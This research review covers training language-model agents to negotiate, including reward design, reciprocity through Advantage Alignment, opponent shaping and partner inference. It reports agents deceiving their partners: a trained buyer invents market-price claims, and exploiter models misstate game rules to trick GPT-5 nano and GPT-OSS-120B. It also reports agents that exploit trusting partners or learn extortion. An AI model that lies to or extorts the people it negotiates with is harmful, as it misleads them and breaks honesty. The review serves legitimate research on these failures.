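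Conceding slowly lets a buyer pay different sellers different prices. Suppose the bicycle buyer doesn't know whether the seller's limit is $200 or $260. He can offer $220 first and go to $270 only after a refusal. If the two types of seller are equally common and those with the lower limit take the first offer, the buyer pays $245 on average and still gets the bicycle from both types. A buyer who starts at $270 to be agreeable pays that to everyone. The method fails if sellers with low limits learn to wait for the second offer, so the buyer can't raise his price too quickly or too predictably.

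Bergemann and colleagues then trained versions of Qwen3 with 8 and 14 billion parameters in two stages. Imitating synthetic negotiations about doubled the models' share of the surplus but reduced their deal rate. Reinforcement learning against a fixed frontier model restored the deal rate but lost much of the gain in share. The researchers attribute this to the reward, which did not distinguish a sensible walk-away from a harmful acceptance. Liu and colleagues got the opposite result with the same learning algorithm, using a reward that punished harmful offers and a training seller that could be persuaded to lower its price. An agent trained on its own payoff seems to become only as firm as its reward and training partner make worthwhile.

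Some of what the models learned in the imitation stage still applied with new partners. The trained models' surplus shares varied less between cheap and expensive goods, even against opponents they had not met in training. They had probably learned to bargain in proportion to an item's value instead of memorising prices. This is useful with a new partner, but an agent that does it can still give away the same large share at every price level.

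Another way to stop a profit-seeking agent from losing deals is to reward it for closing them. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada et al., 2026) scores a buyer on its share of the surplus, how far it brings the price down from the seller's first demand, and how closely the purchase matches what it wanted. The paper sets the weights, about 1.01, 0.88 and 1.10 respectively, from the choices of 180 people who compared pairs of negotiations. The combined score predicted those choices better than profit alone did (0.80 against 0.68 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing).

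In the bicycle sale, the seller opens at $340, so a price of $250 scores about 2.18 and a price of $220 about 2.67. If failed talks score nothing, holding out for $220 instead of accepting $250 is worthwhile only when the risk of losing the deal is below 18%. If surplus share were the only reward, the buyer should accept a risk of up to 38%. The formula therefore discourages risking the deal for a better price, but it can also reward overpaying. Surplus share cannot fall below zero in the formula, so a deal at $310, above the buyer's limit, would still score about 1.3. A developer who trained on this score would need a separate rule against overpaying.

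All three parts of the score concern the buyer, so it does not protect the seller. At least in this survey, people judged how good a negotiator was by what the buyer got.

### Selective concession

Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, apply own-payoff training to negotiations over more than price. Their method, SocialRL, trains a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in six settings: two games of dividing items, a job offer with five terms, two price negotiations and scheduling a meeting. A model trained for each setting averaged 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, up from 0.39 before training. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.61 and GPT-5.5 averaged 0.71.

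For the item-division games and the job offer, the reward rises with the agent's payoff along an S-shaped curve, which is steepest at a reference point that Hua and colleagues calculate for each case. In the item games, this point is usually the most the agent could get from a split that wastes nothing and leaves neither side preferring the other's bundle. For a reference point of 0.5, the curve gives these values.

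| Agent's payoff | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

Hua and colleagues chose the curve to make easy and hard cases comparable, but it also makes more risk worth taking when the agent has less than a fair share, and less risk worth taking when it has more. An agent that could have 0.3 for certain should hold out for 0.5 as long as the risk of no deal is below 54%, compared with 40% if the reward simply equalled the payoff. An agent that already has 0.9 should try for everything only if the risk is below 5%, compared with 10%.

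After training, the agents gave up what they valued less and held on to what they valued more. In the camping game, from which Wu and colleagues took their tasks, the untrained model asked for all three food packages and dropped to one after a single refusal. The trained model held out for at least two and gave up packages it valued less. The share of games in which it conceded too much fell from 17.3% to 13.6%, whereas imitating examples alone had raised it to 29.4%. In the job negotiation, the worker got its preferred workplace in about 70% of agreements, up from 39%.

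In the two price negotiations, the largest change was that the agents stopped revealing their bargaining position. In one, 62% of the untrained buyer's opening messages revealed its limit or budget, and after training almost none did. In the other, a seller listed an item at $275 and the buyer hoped to pay $209. The untrained buyer opened at $209 and paid $275. The trained buyer offered $150 and then $165, turned down $250, and bought the item for $190.

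The trained agents also refused more often, usually with a reason or a counteroffer. Refusals rose from at most 3% of moves before training to about 14% in one item game and 20% in the job negotiation. The agents stayed courteous. In the camping game, the share of polite messages rose from 16% to 59%, while the share with firm commitments rose from 1% to 11%.

The buyer's new firmness relied partly on made-up claims about market prices. The share of its messages that mentioned market prices rose from 3.7% to 29.6% after the imitation stage, although it had no information about other sellers' prices. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that the buyer made up some of these references and count this as a limitation.

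Another drawback appeared in scheduling, where the trained agent booked a meeting in 74% of cases, compared with 92% for a version without this training. But it got its user's favourite slot more than twice as often, in 38% of cases. The reward for a meeting at the worst available time is no higher than for no meeting, so the agent had no reason to accept one, even though a user who needs the meeting to happen would prefer it to none.

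Training in one setting did not always help in another. Training on one price negotiation raised the score in a second from 0.17, the untrained level, to 0.49, but training on scheduling lowered the score in the first from 0.32 to 0.17. A developer therefore can't assume that an agent that is firm about dates will be firm about money. Hua and colleagues tested each agent against three opponents they do not name, so the results are better evidence about new scenarios than about unfamiliar partners.

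### Telling firmness from aggression

Firmness and aggression can produce the same surplus share. A seller who gets $270 from everyone may have held out against hagglers or overcharged people who trusted her. To tell these apart, a tester also needs to know how many feasible deals the agent lost, what its partners earned, and whether its statements were true. Each study of trained agents covers part of this.

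| Study | Lost deals | Partner's payoff | Honesty | Partner from outside the training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Yes | Only by calculation | No | GPT-5.4 |
| Miceli-Barone and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| Hua and colleagues | In some settings | No | Only invented market prices | Opponents not named |

This evidence suggests that agents can be firm without being aggressive, but that a plain profit reward does not produce this behavior. The strongest support comes from Hua and colleagues' item games, where one trained agent failed to reach a deal in only 0.5% of games, compared with 4.5% after imitation alone, and still protected what it valued. Having several issues to trade helps, as it did for the agreeable agents in Noh and Chang's games. When price was the only issue, the trained agents gained mostly at their partners' expense, and the clearest gains came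 with misleading claims.

None of these studies tested agents against a fair partner that does not give in to pressure, which would be the most informative test. Suppose a bicycle seller opens at $250, stays there, and walks away if the first offer is insulting. An agent that is only firm should check that the price suits it and accept. The buyer that offered $10 for a $70 cologne would probably lose the sale and $50 of surplus. An agent passes the test if it accepts the fair price but also refuses $290 from a seller who could take less.

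Honesty may be the easiest of the three measures to train for. The trainer knows both sides' limits, so it can automatically penalize an agent that falsely says it can go no higher. Miceli-Barone and colleagues call for such honesty constraints but did not test any, so it is unknown how much surplus an agent would lose under them. The loss need not be large, since the untrained agents in their game that knew their partner's limit and misled it about their own still got less than half of the surplus.

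## Training reciprocity with Advantage Alignment

Agents trained on their own payoff took the most from the partners who gave way most easily, while agents trained on the sum of both payoffs cooperated with everyone. Rewarding reciprocity directly would require deciding which moves count as defections, which is often unclear in bargaining. Piche and colleagues avoid this problem with Advantage Alignment. The agent still learns from its own payoff, but training also credits it for helping its partner when the game has gone well for the agent so far, and for hurting its partner when the game has gone badly. This credit is calculated entirely from payoffs, so nobody has to define a defection.

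### Three games with the same temptation

The researchers used three ten-round games. The first is the iterated prisoner's dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs. The prompt leaves out the game's name and labels the moves A and B, so that a model cannot simply repeat what it has read about the dilemma.

In the second game, Split No-Comm, two agents divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls in every round without exchanging messages. An item is worth 1 or 10 to each agent, and both can see all the values. One category is always worth more to the first agent, another more to the second, and the third the same to both. Both agents propose at the same time how many of each item to keep. If their requests for a category add up to ten or less, each gets what it asked for. Otherwise they split the category in proportion to their requests, so requests for 10 and 5 balls yield 6⅔ and 3⅓.

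The third game is Trust-and-Split, described earlier. Each player has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and each of ten coins is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. After exchanging messages, the players divide the coins under the same rule.

The table gives average points per round. The figures for the second and third games follow from the rules if a cooperator leaves each item to whoever values it more and splits it equally when the values match, and a defector always asks for everything. The Trust-and-Split figures also depend on both players being honest about their hands.

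| Outcome for the agent | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 127.5 | 50 |
| Both defect | 1 | 82.5 | 27.5 |
| Only the agent defects | 5 | 141.7 | 52.5 |
| Only the partner defects | 0 | 68.3 | 25 |

In Split No-Comm, an agent gains about 14 points by defecting, whatever its partner does, and its partner loses about 59. In Trust-and-Split, the agent gains 2.5 and its partner loses 25. The temptation to defect is therefore much weaker than in Axelrod's prisoner's dilemma, and mild retaliation is enough to remove it. In Axelrod's game, defecting once against tit-for-tat and then returning to cooperation is profitable if the chance of another round is below two thirds. The threshold is 24% in Split No-Comm and 10% in Trust-and-Split.

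The games also differ from a price negotiation in that every round ends in a division, so an agent that demands everything never loses the deal. Piche and colleagues chose this rule so that both agents would learn something from every round, but it removes one of the main risks of aggressive bargaining.

### Ordinary training makes both copies greedy

The researchers first used ordinary reinforcement learning to train Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Each model played against a copy of itself, with each copy rewarded only for its own payoff. In all three games, every model ended up with about the payoff that two defectors would get.

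In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models started with better results than mutual defection, then gradually got worse. In the other two games, the Qwen models improved for a while before their results collapsed, while the Llama and Gemma models started badly and became greedy without improving first. In Split No-Comm, the agents learned to ask for ten of every item, including items they valued less than their partner did. In Trust-and-Split, they told the truth about their hands but still claimed all the coins.

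Each copy's training treats the other copy's behaviour as fixed, so claiming every coin seems to earn 2.5 points a round more than sharing. The reward therefore pushes both copies to claim every coin, and once they do, each earns 27.5 instead of 50. This small incentive was enough to override any cooperative habits the models had from their earlier training.

### How the added term works

Opponent shaping dates from 2018, when a method called LOLA accounted for the other player's learning. LOLA simulates the partner's next training update and calculates how the agent's own behaviour would change it. This requires the partner's parameters, and Piche and colleagues note that the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes it impractical for language models.

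Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a way to get a similar effect with less computation. They assume that the partner learns to maximise its own return and chooses an action more often the more it expects to gain from it. An agent can then influence its partner by changing how much the partner gains from its actions.

Suppose the partner did something in round 1 that helped the agent. If the agent does something good for the partner in round 2, the partner's earlier move has paid off better than it otherwise would have, so the partner will make that move more often in future games. If the partner's move hurt the agent, the agent should make it pay off worse by doing something bad for the partner in round 2. Duque and colleagues derive this from the standard formula for reinforcement learning, with some approximations, and the result is the credit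 that training gives the agent for its move in round *t*:

*C*ₜ = *A*ₜ + βγ *B*ₜ (γ*A*ₜ₋₁ + γ²*A*ₜ₋₂ + … )

*A* and *B* are the advantages of the agent and its partner, meaning how much better each player did from that round to the end of the game than expected. The credit makes the move more likely next time if it is positive and less likely if it is negative.

The first term, *A*ₜ, is ordinary training on the agent's own payoff. The bracket sums the agent's advantages in earlier rounds, which measures how well the game has gone for it so far. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, gives older rounds less weight. The coefficient β scales the whole added term, so setting it to zero leaves only ordinary training.

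The next table uses invented advantages to show round 2 of a game with β = 1 and γ = 0.9, the settings Piche and colleagues used for Split No-Comm. With these settings, the added term is 0.81 times the agent's advantage in round 1 times its partner's advantage in round 2. Cooperating in round 2 has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 3 for its partner, while defecting has an advantage of 1 for the agent and −3 for its partner.

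| Agent's advantage in round 1 | Its move in round 2 | Its own advantage | Partner's advantage | Added term | Total credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | Cooperate | −1 | +3 | +4.86 | +3.86 |
| +2 | Defect | +1 | −3 | −4.86 | −3.86 |
| −2 | Cooperate | −1 | +3 | −4.86 | −5.86 |
| −2 | Defect | +1 | −3 | +4.86 | +5.86 |

Ordinary training uses only the third column, which favours defecting in both cases. With the added term, the agent learns to cooperate if its partner treated it well in round 1 and to defect if its partner treated it badly. In effect, the weight on the partner's gain is +1.62 after a good first round and −1.62 after a bad one. Because the weight changes sign with the history, it can produce reciprocity in Axelrod's dilemma, which a fixed weight cannot do.

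The history in the formula consists of the agent's own results, not its partner's moves, so it doesn't always reflect how the partner behaved. An agent that cheated a trusting partner in round 1 has a positive history, so the term rewards it for being kind in round 2. An agent that was unlucky has a negative history, so the term rewards it for punishing a partner who did nothing wrong.

### Removing luck and keeping old partners

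Luck makes advantages hard to measure in Trust-and-Split, because the trainer has to separate the small effect of a player's choice from the draw of the hands. A player who cooperates gets 100 points in a round with the winning hand and none with the losing hand, while the choice between cooperating and defecting changes its average by only 2.5 points.

A common way to estimate an agent's advantage is to train a second network to predict its expected return, but Piche and colleagues say this has often been unstable for language models. Instead, they divide the games into groups and use the same random seed within each group, so every game in a group has the same hands or item values in each round. An agent's advantage is its return from a given round onwards minus the average return in the group's other games. For example, if four games with the same hands return 210, 230, 190 and 210 points,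 the second game's advantage is 230 minus the average of the other three, or about 27.

This removes differences due to the random draw, but the games in a group can still have different histories. If the partner began to defect in round 2 of one game, the agent's return from round 5 onwards will probably be low in that game, whatever the agent does in round 5. The advantage therefore reflects the whole course of play more than a single decision, and Piche and colleagues list better advantage estimates as future work.

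Training also uses a buffer of earlier versions of the agent. The agent plays half of its games against its current self and the other half against an earlier version drawn from the buffer. Storing these versions takes little space because training changes only a small add-on to the model, about 0.1% of its size. The buffer is meant to vary the opponents, since two copies that have both learned to defect give each other no reason to try anything else.

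The buffer alone does not produce cooperation, since three training runs with β, the strength of the added term, set to zero failed to learn cooperative strategies. If β is too small, the agents turn greedy as before. If it is too large, they can raise the added term by doing badly themselves, because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one and an agent whose own advantages are negative gets credit for harming its partner. The researchers chose the smallest value that reliably moved training away from greed, which was 0.5 for the prisoner's dilemma, 1 for Split No-Comm and 2 for Trust-and-Split.

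### How the trained agents treat different partners

In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents learned tit-for-tat. They cooperated with copies of themselves and with constant cooperators, and they lost to a constant defector only in the first round. Duque and colleagues had found a similar result with small neural networks, averaging over ten training runs.

The results for Split No-Comm are less clear-cut. The table gives points per round, averaged over eight training runs, and compares them with what a pure tit-for-tat player would earn over ten rounds under the rules.

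| Partner | Trained agent | Its partner | Tit-for-tat | Its partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 109.8 | 109.8 | 127.5 | 127.5 |
| Constant defector | 82.0 | 86.5 | 81.1 | 88.4 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 134.0 | 102.7 | 127.5 | 127.5 |

The agents protect themselves well. A constant defector earns 82.5 against another defector, only 4 points more against a trained agent, and 59 more against an unconditional cooperator. Paired with copies of themselves, the agents earn 86% of what full cooperation would give. Part of the shortfall comes from two of the eight training runs, which never left mutual defection. If those two earned 82.5, the other six averaged about 119, or 93% of full cooperation.

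The last row is less reassuring because the trained agents take advantage of kind partners. They earn 6.5 points more than they would from full cooperation, while the cooperator earns about 25 fewer. The two failed runs again explain some of this. If they behaved like constant defectors, the other six agents averaged about 131 points against the cooperator, and the cooperator averaged about 114. So even the successful agents seem to have taken more than their share, though much less than a defector would.

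A likely reason is that the agents had little practice with partners who never retaliate. They trained only with current and earlier versions of themselves, and the versions that had learned to reciprocate would have punished greed. The first part of the credit still rewards the agent's own payoff, and taking a few extra hats from a partner who does not object increases that payoff. A conciliatory agent therefore does far better with a partner trained to reciprocate than with a defector, but it still gets less than a fair share.

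The agents also punished defection in different ways. In the first version of the paper, Piche and colleagues compared the agents' strategy in Split No-Comm to *grim trigger*, under which a single defection can lead to permanent retaliation. In a game printed in the revised version, an agent answered one defection by defecting for two rounds and then cooperated again. A grim-trigger agent would be a poor match for a partner that makes mistakes or has an unusual idea of what is fair.

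### The cooperators trained on summed payoffs

Because the players in Trust-and-Split have to talk, the researchers could not write a fixed cooperator or defector to test against. Instead, they used reinforcement learning to train defectors to maximize their own payoff and cooperators to maximize the sum of both players' payoffs.

Two cooperators earned 50 points each per round, the highest possible total. When a cooperator was paired with a defector, the cooperator earned 17.5 points and the defector 50.6, so the pair's total fell from 100 to about 68. The defector gained only 0.6 points by being greedy, while the cooperator lost 32.5. This shows how training on summed payoffs leaves a language agent open to exploitation.

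The cooperators scored 17.5 points a round against defectors, less than the 25 they should have earned by honestly claiming all the coins whenever they had the winning hand, since a defector would still have left them half. They must therefore sometimes have asked for fewer than all the coins when the coins were worth more to them.

The agents trained with Advantage Alignment did well with cooperators and with copies of themselves, and they almost always defected against defectors. In one game shown in the paper, the partner claimed all ten coins in round 6, although they were worth more to the agent. The agent then claimed all ten in round 7, when it had the losing hand. The partner asked for none in round 8, and in round 9 the agent did the same, leaving the coins to the partner, who valued them more. In an informal check, the researchers also chatted with the agents and described the hands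 in different ways, and the agents coped.

### Models trained to exploit one fixed agent

Scripted defectors are predictable, so the researchers also trained exploiters, each against one frozen player in Trust-and-Split.

The first frozen players were two OpenAI models with no training in the game: the small GPT-5 nano and the much larger, openly released GPT-OSS-120B. The exploiter trained against GPT-5 nano was Qwen2.5-7B, which has 7 billion parameters. It began badly, but after about 150 training steps it was earning more than GPT-5 nano, and the gap kept growing.

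The exploiters won by making false claims about the rules. When an exploiter had the losing hand in rock-paper-scissors, it sometimes misstated which hand beats which, so that the coins appeared to be worth more to it, and then proposed a split on that basis. Both OpenAI models accepted such claims. GPT-OSS-120B used its reasoning for arithmetic and did not consider that its partner might be lying. The game reveals both hands after each round, so the models could have noticed the trick and stopped believing the claims.

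This kind of attack is cheap. Training against GPT-5 nano took about 56 hours on one high-end graphics processor and about $300 in fees, although the cost still limited Piche and colleagues to one run. GPT-OSS-120B played at its low reasoning setting and might have caught some of the lies at a higher one. Both models date from 2025. The results are still a warning to anyone who deploys a fixed agent that others can practise against, since a much smaller model found a weakness that was not obvious from ordinary play.

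The researchers then trained new exploiters against six frozen agents from Advantage Alignment. On average, the exploiters learned to cooperate, because cooperation is the best reply to an agent that retaliates.

This result is weaker than it looks, partly because the test included only the six agents that had learned to maximise the joint payoff and left out the two failed runs. The frozen agents had also practised this game for about 48 hours each, while GPT-5 nano and GPT-OSS-120B had only their instructions, so some of the difference may come from familiarity with the game. An agent trained to be greedy would also be hard to exploit, but the reciprocal agents differ in that their exploiters ended up cooperating.

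The exploiters also had little to gain. An exploiter gains 2.5 points from a successful defection and loses 25 from a round of retaliation, so an agent that retaliates only some of the time would still deter it. In a game with a stronger temptation, such as Axelrod's dilemma or the sale of a bicycle to a buyer the seller will never see again, the same agent might be exploited. The tests also did not include an extorter or a partner who threatens to leave.

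### When the training fails

In Trust-and-Split, as in Split No-Comm, two of the eight training runs ended in constant defection. In the prisoner's dilemma, one run was unstable. Piche and colleagues trace the poor runs to a technical fault late in training. The probabilities the model assigned to its text during generation stopped matching the ones used to update the model, which made the updates unreliable. The model's language then drifted, and it began to break the required answer format.

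Another possible cause is that the added term contributes nothing once two players have reached a Nash equilibrium, as Duque and colleagues prove. The term therefore won't disrupt tit-for-tat, but constant defection by both players is also an equilibrium. Once both copies have settled into defection, the term won't move them out of it, so success may depend on what happens early in training.

The method also failed on another model family, the open Olmo 3 models, where training diverged. A developer could work around an occasional bad run by training several agents and keeping the good ones, but planning is harder when the method works for only some model families.

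Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, could not reproduce the published prisoner's dilemma result for the original, small-network version of Advantage Alignment. They found no released code for the experiment, so they rebuilt the method from the original paper's description and the code of a closely related method. The original paper does not give its payoffs, so they tried two sets, with three runs each. Details missing from that paper may explain the failure. It is only weak evidence about the language-model version, for which Piche and colleagues have released their code, but it is a reason to wait for independent replications before relying on either version.

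Piche and colleagues trained and tested only pairs of agents. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) extends the formula to larger groups by adding up the other players' advantages and multiplying the sum by the agent's own history. That history is a single number, so when there is more than one partner it does not show which was responsible for the agent's results. If one of two partners cheated and the other was generous, and the agent did badly overall, the agent gets credit for hurting both.

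Finally, training requires the partner's rewards, because the formula includes the partner's advantage. In self-play the trainer runs both copies and so has these rewards, and the finished agent does not need them. But the requirement rules out learning from live negotiations with another company, whose reservation value is private. When Duque and colleagues compared their method with ordinary training in a negotiation game, they made both sides' values public so that their method would not benefit unfairly from the partner's private information.

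### Shapers that meet other shapers

Opponent shaping can teach a learner to give in rather than cooperate. Lee and colleagues show this with their method, DUOS, which discovers a training rule by trial and error instead of deriving one. The rule relies on the agent's own payoff table and on the moves and rewards the agent has observed.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents using DUOS cooperated in 93% of rounds. Against a naive learner, which treats its partner's behaviour as fixed and improves its own payoff step by step, DUOS ended up cooperating in 16% of rounds while its partner cooperated in 93%. DUOS averaged 3.96 points a round in these games, and the naive learner averaged 0.90, which is less than it would have got by always defecting. When Lee and colleagues replayed the games with DUOS keeping its final strategy from the first match, the naive learner cooperated in only 14% of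 rounds, so DUOS had trained its partner to submit by changing its own behaviour over time.

The same tournament included several other shaping methods, and most of them did badly together. The table uses Axelrod's payoffs, so full cooperation would give each player 3. M-FOS, SHAPER and POLA-OM\* are shaping methods taken or adapted from earlier papers. LOLA-OM is a version of LOLA that estimates its partner's strategy from the partner's moves.

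| Pair | First player's average | Second player's average |
|---|---|---|
| DUOS and a copy | 2.93 | 2.93 |
| DUOS and LOLA-OM | 2.58 | 2.76 |
| DUOS and M-FOS | 1.73 | 2.00 |
| M-FOS and SHAPER | 1.42 | 1.35 |
| SHAPER and POLA-OM\* | 1.61 | 1.59 |
| DUOS and a naive learner | 3.96 | 0.90 |

These are small networks that learn as they play, and they do not include Advantage Alignment because the reproduction failed. The table is still relevant to held-out partners, because two agents that are each good at steering a partner towards cooperation can fail to cooperate when they try to steer each other. Piche and colleagues' agents played against cooperators, defectors and exploiters, but not against any agent that another team had trained to reciprocate using its own method.

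Lee and colleagues also trained their rule against exploiters, then added those exploiters to its training partners. In matching pennies, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, this reduced an exploiter's potential gain from 0.376 to 0.144 per round. In the prisoner's dilemma, it did not clearly change the rule's average score in the tournament.

### Reciprocity from the agent's own reward

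*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) removes the need to know the partner's rewards. The agent learns a model that predicts how its partner will respond to each move the agent might make. The agent then judges how good the outcome is for the partner by applying its own payoffs with the roles reversed.

Their prisoner's dilemma pays 4 to a lone defector, 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 0 to a lone cooperator. An agent that gives its partner's side full weight values cooperating at 3 + 3 = 6 and defecting at 4 + 0 = 4 if it expects its partner to cooperate. If it expects its partner to defect, it values cooperating at 0 + 4 = 4 and defecting at 1 + 1 = 2. It therefore cooperates in both cases, as an agent trained on summed payoffs would, though it has never seen its partner's reward. If the partner's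 side is subtracted instead, the agent defects in both cases.

The agent learns a cooperative policy and a defecting policy and switches between them. It starts by cooperating. After each move, it calculates how much less it gained from the partner's action than it would expect to gain from a cooperative partner, and adds the difference to a running total that cannot fall below zero. When the total passes a set threshold, the agent defects for a fixed number of steps, then resets the total and cooperates again.

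Unlike copying the last move, keeping a running total lets an agent overlook one small slip but still punish many. In principle, this could catch a buyer who gives up $10 while the seller gives up $120, even though no single offer looks like a defection. The method has not been tested on offers and counteroffers, though, and someone would still have to set the threshold.

Morri and colleagues tested small neural networks, not language models. To see whether the agent could resist exploitation, they paired it with a partner trained to maximise its own payoff using PPO, a standard learning method. They first used an agent with only the cooperative policy. The table gives each player's reward in three games. In the stag hunt, two players do best by hunting together. The traveler's dilemma here uses numbers from 2 to 10.

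| Game | Cooperative policy only | PPO partner | Reward each if both cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.7 | 3.7 | 3 |
| Stag hunt | 2.9 | 3.8 | 4 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 4.9 | 8.5 | 10 |

When the agent could switch between its policies, it and its partner together earned 5.99 of a possible 6 in the prisoner's dilemma, while two PPO players earned 2. The result was the same whether the researchers froze the agent's policies first or let it learn alongside its partner. The frozen version is much the same test as Piche and colleagues' exploiters, and in both the partner learned to cooperate because nothing else earned more. In the traveler's dilemma, the frozen agent and its partner earned 19.3 of a possible 20, but the pair that learned together earned only 16.8.

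Switching helped less in a game where the players mainly had to coordinate. In CleanUp-Lite, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, cleaning earns nothing, and a player can zap the other out of action for five rounds. Two PPO players earned a total of 14. The total rose to 16 when a PPO player was paired with the switching agent and to 18 with the purely cooperative agent, although results varied so much between runs that the order is uncertain. The switching agent tried to zap its partner about twice as often as the cooperative one. An agent that can punish may therefore be too aggressive where patience would work better, a failure that a reciprocal agent should avoid.

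The method also depends more on its partner than it first appears to, because the published update for the cooperative policy includes the partner's probabilities of choosing each action. The agent could presumably use its own predictions of these probabilities instead, but the formula does not show that it does.

Adapting the method to language models would be difficult because it relies on a learned estimate of how much each pair of moves is worth, and Piche and colleagues avoided such estimates as unstable. Exchanging places with the partner also requires both sides to have the same possible moves and the same kind of game. Their payoffs need not be the same size, since Morri and colleagues got good results when the two players' payoffs differed. But the bicycle seller cannot learn what a price of $220 is worth to the buyer by imagining that he is a seller. She gains $20 at that price,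 but his gain depends on a limit she does not know.

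## Working out the partner's type during the exchange

The bicycle seller cannot see the buyer's limit, but she can watch how he bargains. Suppose she thinks he is equally likely to be a haggler, who raises his offer after 80% of refusals, or a hardball negotiator, who raises it after 20%. If she refuses $210 and he repeats it, the chance that he is a hardball negotiator rises to 80%. If she refuses again and he repeats it again, the chance rises to 94%, and she has good reason to stop conceding.

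The seller's own concessions affect how much she learns. If she comes down by $40 after every refusal, even a haggler has a reason to wait. Suppose hagglers then raise their offers only half the time. After two repeated offers, the chance that she faces a hardball negotiator is only 72%, so a conciliatory seller takes longer to recognise a partner who is exploiting her.

To adjust to its partner's type, an agent has to guess that type from the history and change its play to suit. The agents trained with Advantage Alignment had little reason to learn this, because they practised only with current and earlier versions of themselves. More varied training partners would make it worth learning.

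### Training against a mixed pool

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues at Google (2026) tested this idea in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, using a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds. They trained small recurrent neural networks, which carry a memory of the game from round to round, rather than language models. The networks receive only moves and payoffs as input and choose between two actions.

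Each agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against a partner that followed a random rule. A rule consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round, each drawn at random between 0 and 1. The agent was not told which kind of partner it had.

Mutual cooperation earned each player 1 point, and mutual defection earned 0. When only one player defected, the defector gained 2 points and the cooperator lost 1. Cooperating always lowered a player's own score by 1 point and raised its partner's by 2. Against a partner that responds only to the agent's last move, cooperating raises the agent's expected total only if it increases the partner's chance of cooperating next round by more than 50 percentage points, since the partner's cooperation gives the agent 2 points. If the partner's chances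 of cooperating after cooperation and after defection are each drawn at random, this is true of one partner in eight. The agent therefore does best by defecting against most such partners, and it has to identify the exceptions from their behaviour.

Weis and colleagues trained agents with two methods, both based only on the agent's own payoff. The first was A2C, a standard reinforcement-learning method. The second, Predictive Policy Improvement, trains a network to predict the next moves and rewards in a game. Before each move, the agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds for each option, then favours the option with the higher simulated payoff. The researchers retrained the network on the resulting games and repeated the process 30 times.

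In results averaged over ten training runs, the learning agents ended up cooperating with each other under both methods. Agents trained in the ordinary way on their own payoff usually end up defecting against each other, so the researchers broke down the training process to find out why these agents did not.

### From adaptation to extortion to cooperation

In the first step, the researchers trained an agent only against the random rules. When they tested it against particular fixed strategies, it quickly settled on the best reply to each within a single game. Its network did not change during the game, so it adapted using only its memory of the moves so far.

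In the second step, they froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, the kind of strategy Press and Dyson described. An agent that looks for its best reply is easy to extort. Suppose the new agent cooperates 60% of the time after its partner cooperates and never after its partner defects. The adaptive agent earns 0.2 a round by always cooperating and nothing by always defecting, so it learns to cooperate, and the new agent earns 1.4 a round.

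How much the extorters gained depended on the training method. The one trained with Predictive Policy Improvement earned about 0.9 a round, slightly less than the 1 it would have earned from full mutual cooperation, but it kept the larger share of the two players' total. The A2C extorter earned about 1.25, which under these payoffs means its partner earned at most about 0.5. Weis and colleagues say the A2C agent seemed to have found a complicated strategy suited to its frozen partner's particular weaknesses, so some of the difference may come from how easily each frozen agent could be exploited.

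This middle step matters most for anyone who wants an agent to adjust to its partner, because the partner can then influence how the agent behaves. An agent that always defects cannot be extorted, since nothing the partner does changes its behaviour.

In the third step, the researchers trained two extorters against each other. Each rewards the other's cooperation a little, so each gains by cooperating more. In the example, an agent that cooperates gives up 1 point for a 60% chance of cooperation in return, which is worth 1.2 points. Both agents became more cooperative within each game, and training reinforced the change from one game to the next. Two fixed extorters would stay stuck at mutual defection, but these agents could escape because they were still learning.

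Training against the mixed pool combines all three steps. The random rules keep the agents adaptive, which makes extorting them profitable, and learners' attempts to extort each other lead them to cooperate. Partway through training, the agents tried to extort their partners at the start of a game and then became more cooperative with other learners. Once they recognised a rule that did not reward cooperation, they mostly defected.

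The last step was less reliable for A2C. Two A2C extorters moved towards cooperation at first, but some runs later fell back into defection, depending on the random starting point.

### Why labels and uniform partners led to defection

Weis and colleagues also trained agents that were told about their partner at the start of each game. The agent received either the five probabilities of the rule it faced or a signal that its partner was another learner. These agents ended up defecting against other learners.

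With the label, an agent does not need to work out its partner's type from how the partner plays. If it knows the partner's rule, it can learn the best reply to that rule, and it can learn a separate strategy for any partner labelled a learner. It then has no reason to watch how another learner responds. If neither learner adjusts to the other during the game, extortion cannot work, and both still have the usual reason to defect.

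Other agents, trained only against another learner and without the random rules, also ended up defecting. They met too little variety to need a general skill in reading partners. Both results fit the proposed explanation but do not rule out others, such as that the random rules give agents extra practice in situations where cooperation is beneficial.

The study has a further limitation for conciliatory agents, because an agent that has learned to play its best reply will exploit an unconditional cooperator. It distinguishes partners by whether they will retaliate, not by whether they are fair, so a trusting customer and a careless one would both get the worst terms.

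### Whether language models can read a partner

Weis and colleagues expect their result to carry over to language models, which also adapt to what is in their context, but they did not test this. Other experiments suggest that language models can use information about a partner more easily than they can work it out.

In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) had a language model play repeated games of two-option hide-and-seek against programs, some of which predicted the model's next move from its past ones. The seeker wins a point if both players choose the same option, and otherwise the hider wins. The researchers knew exactly how likely each program was to choose each option, so they could check the model's predictions as well as its score.

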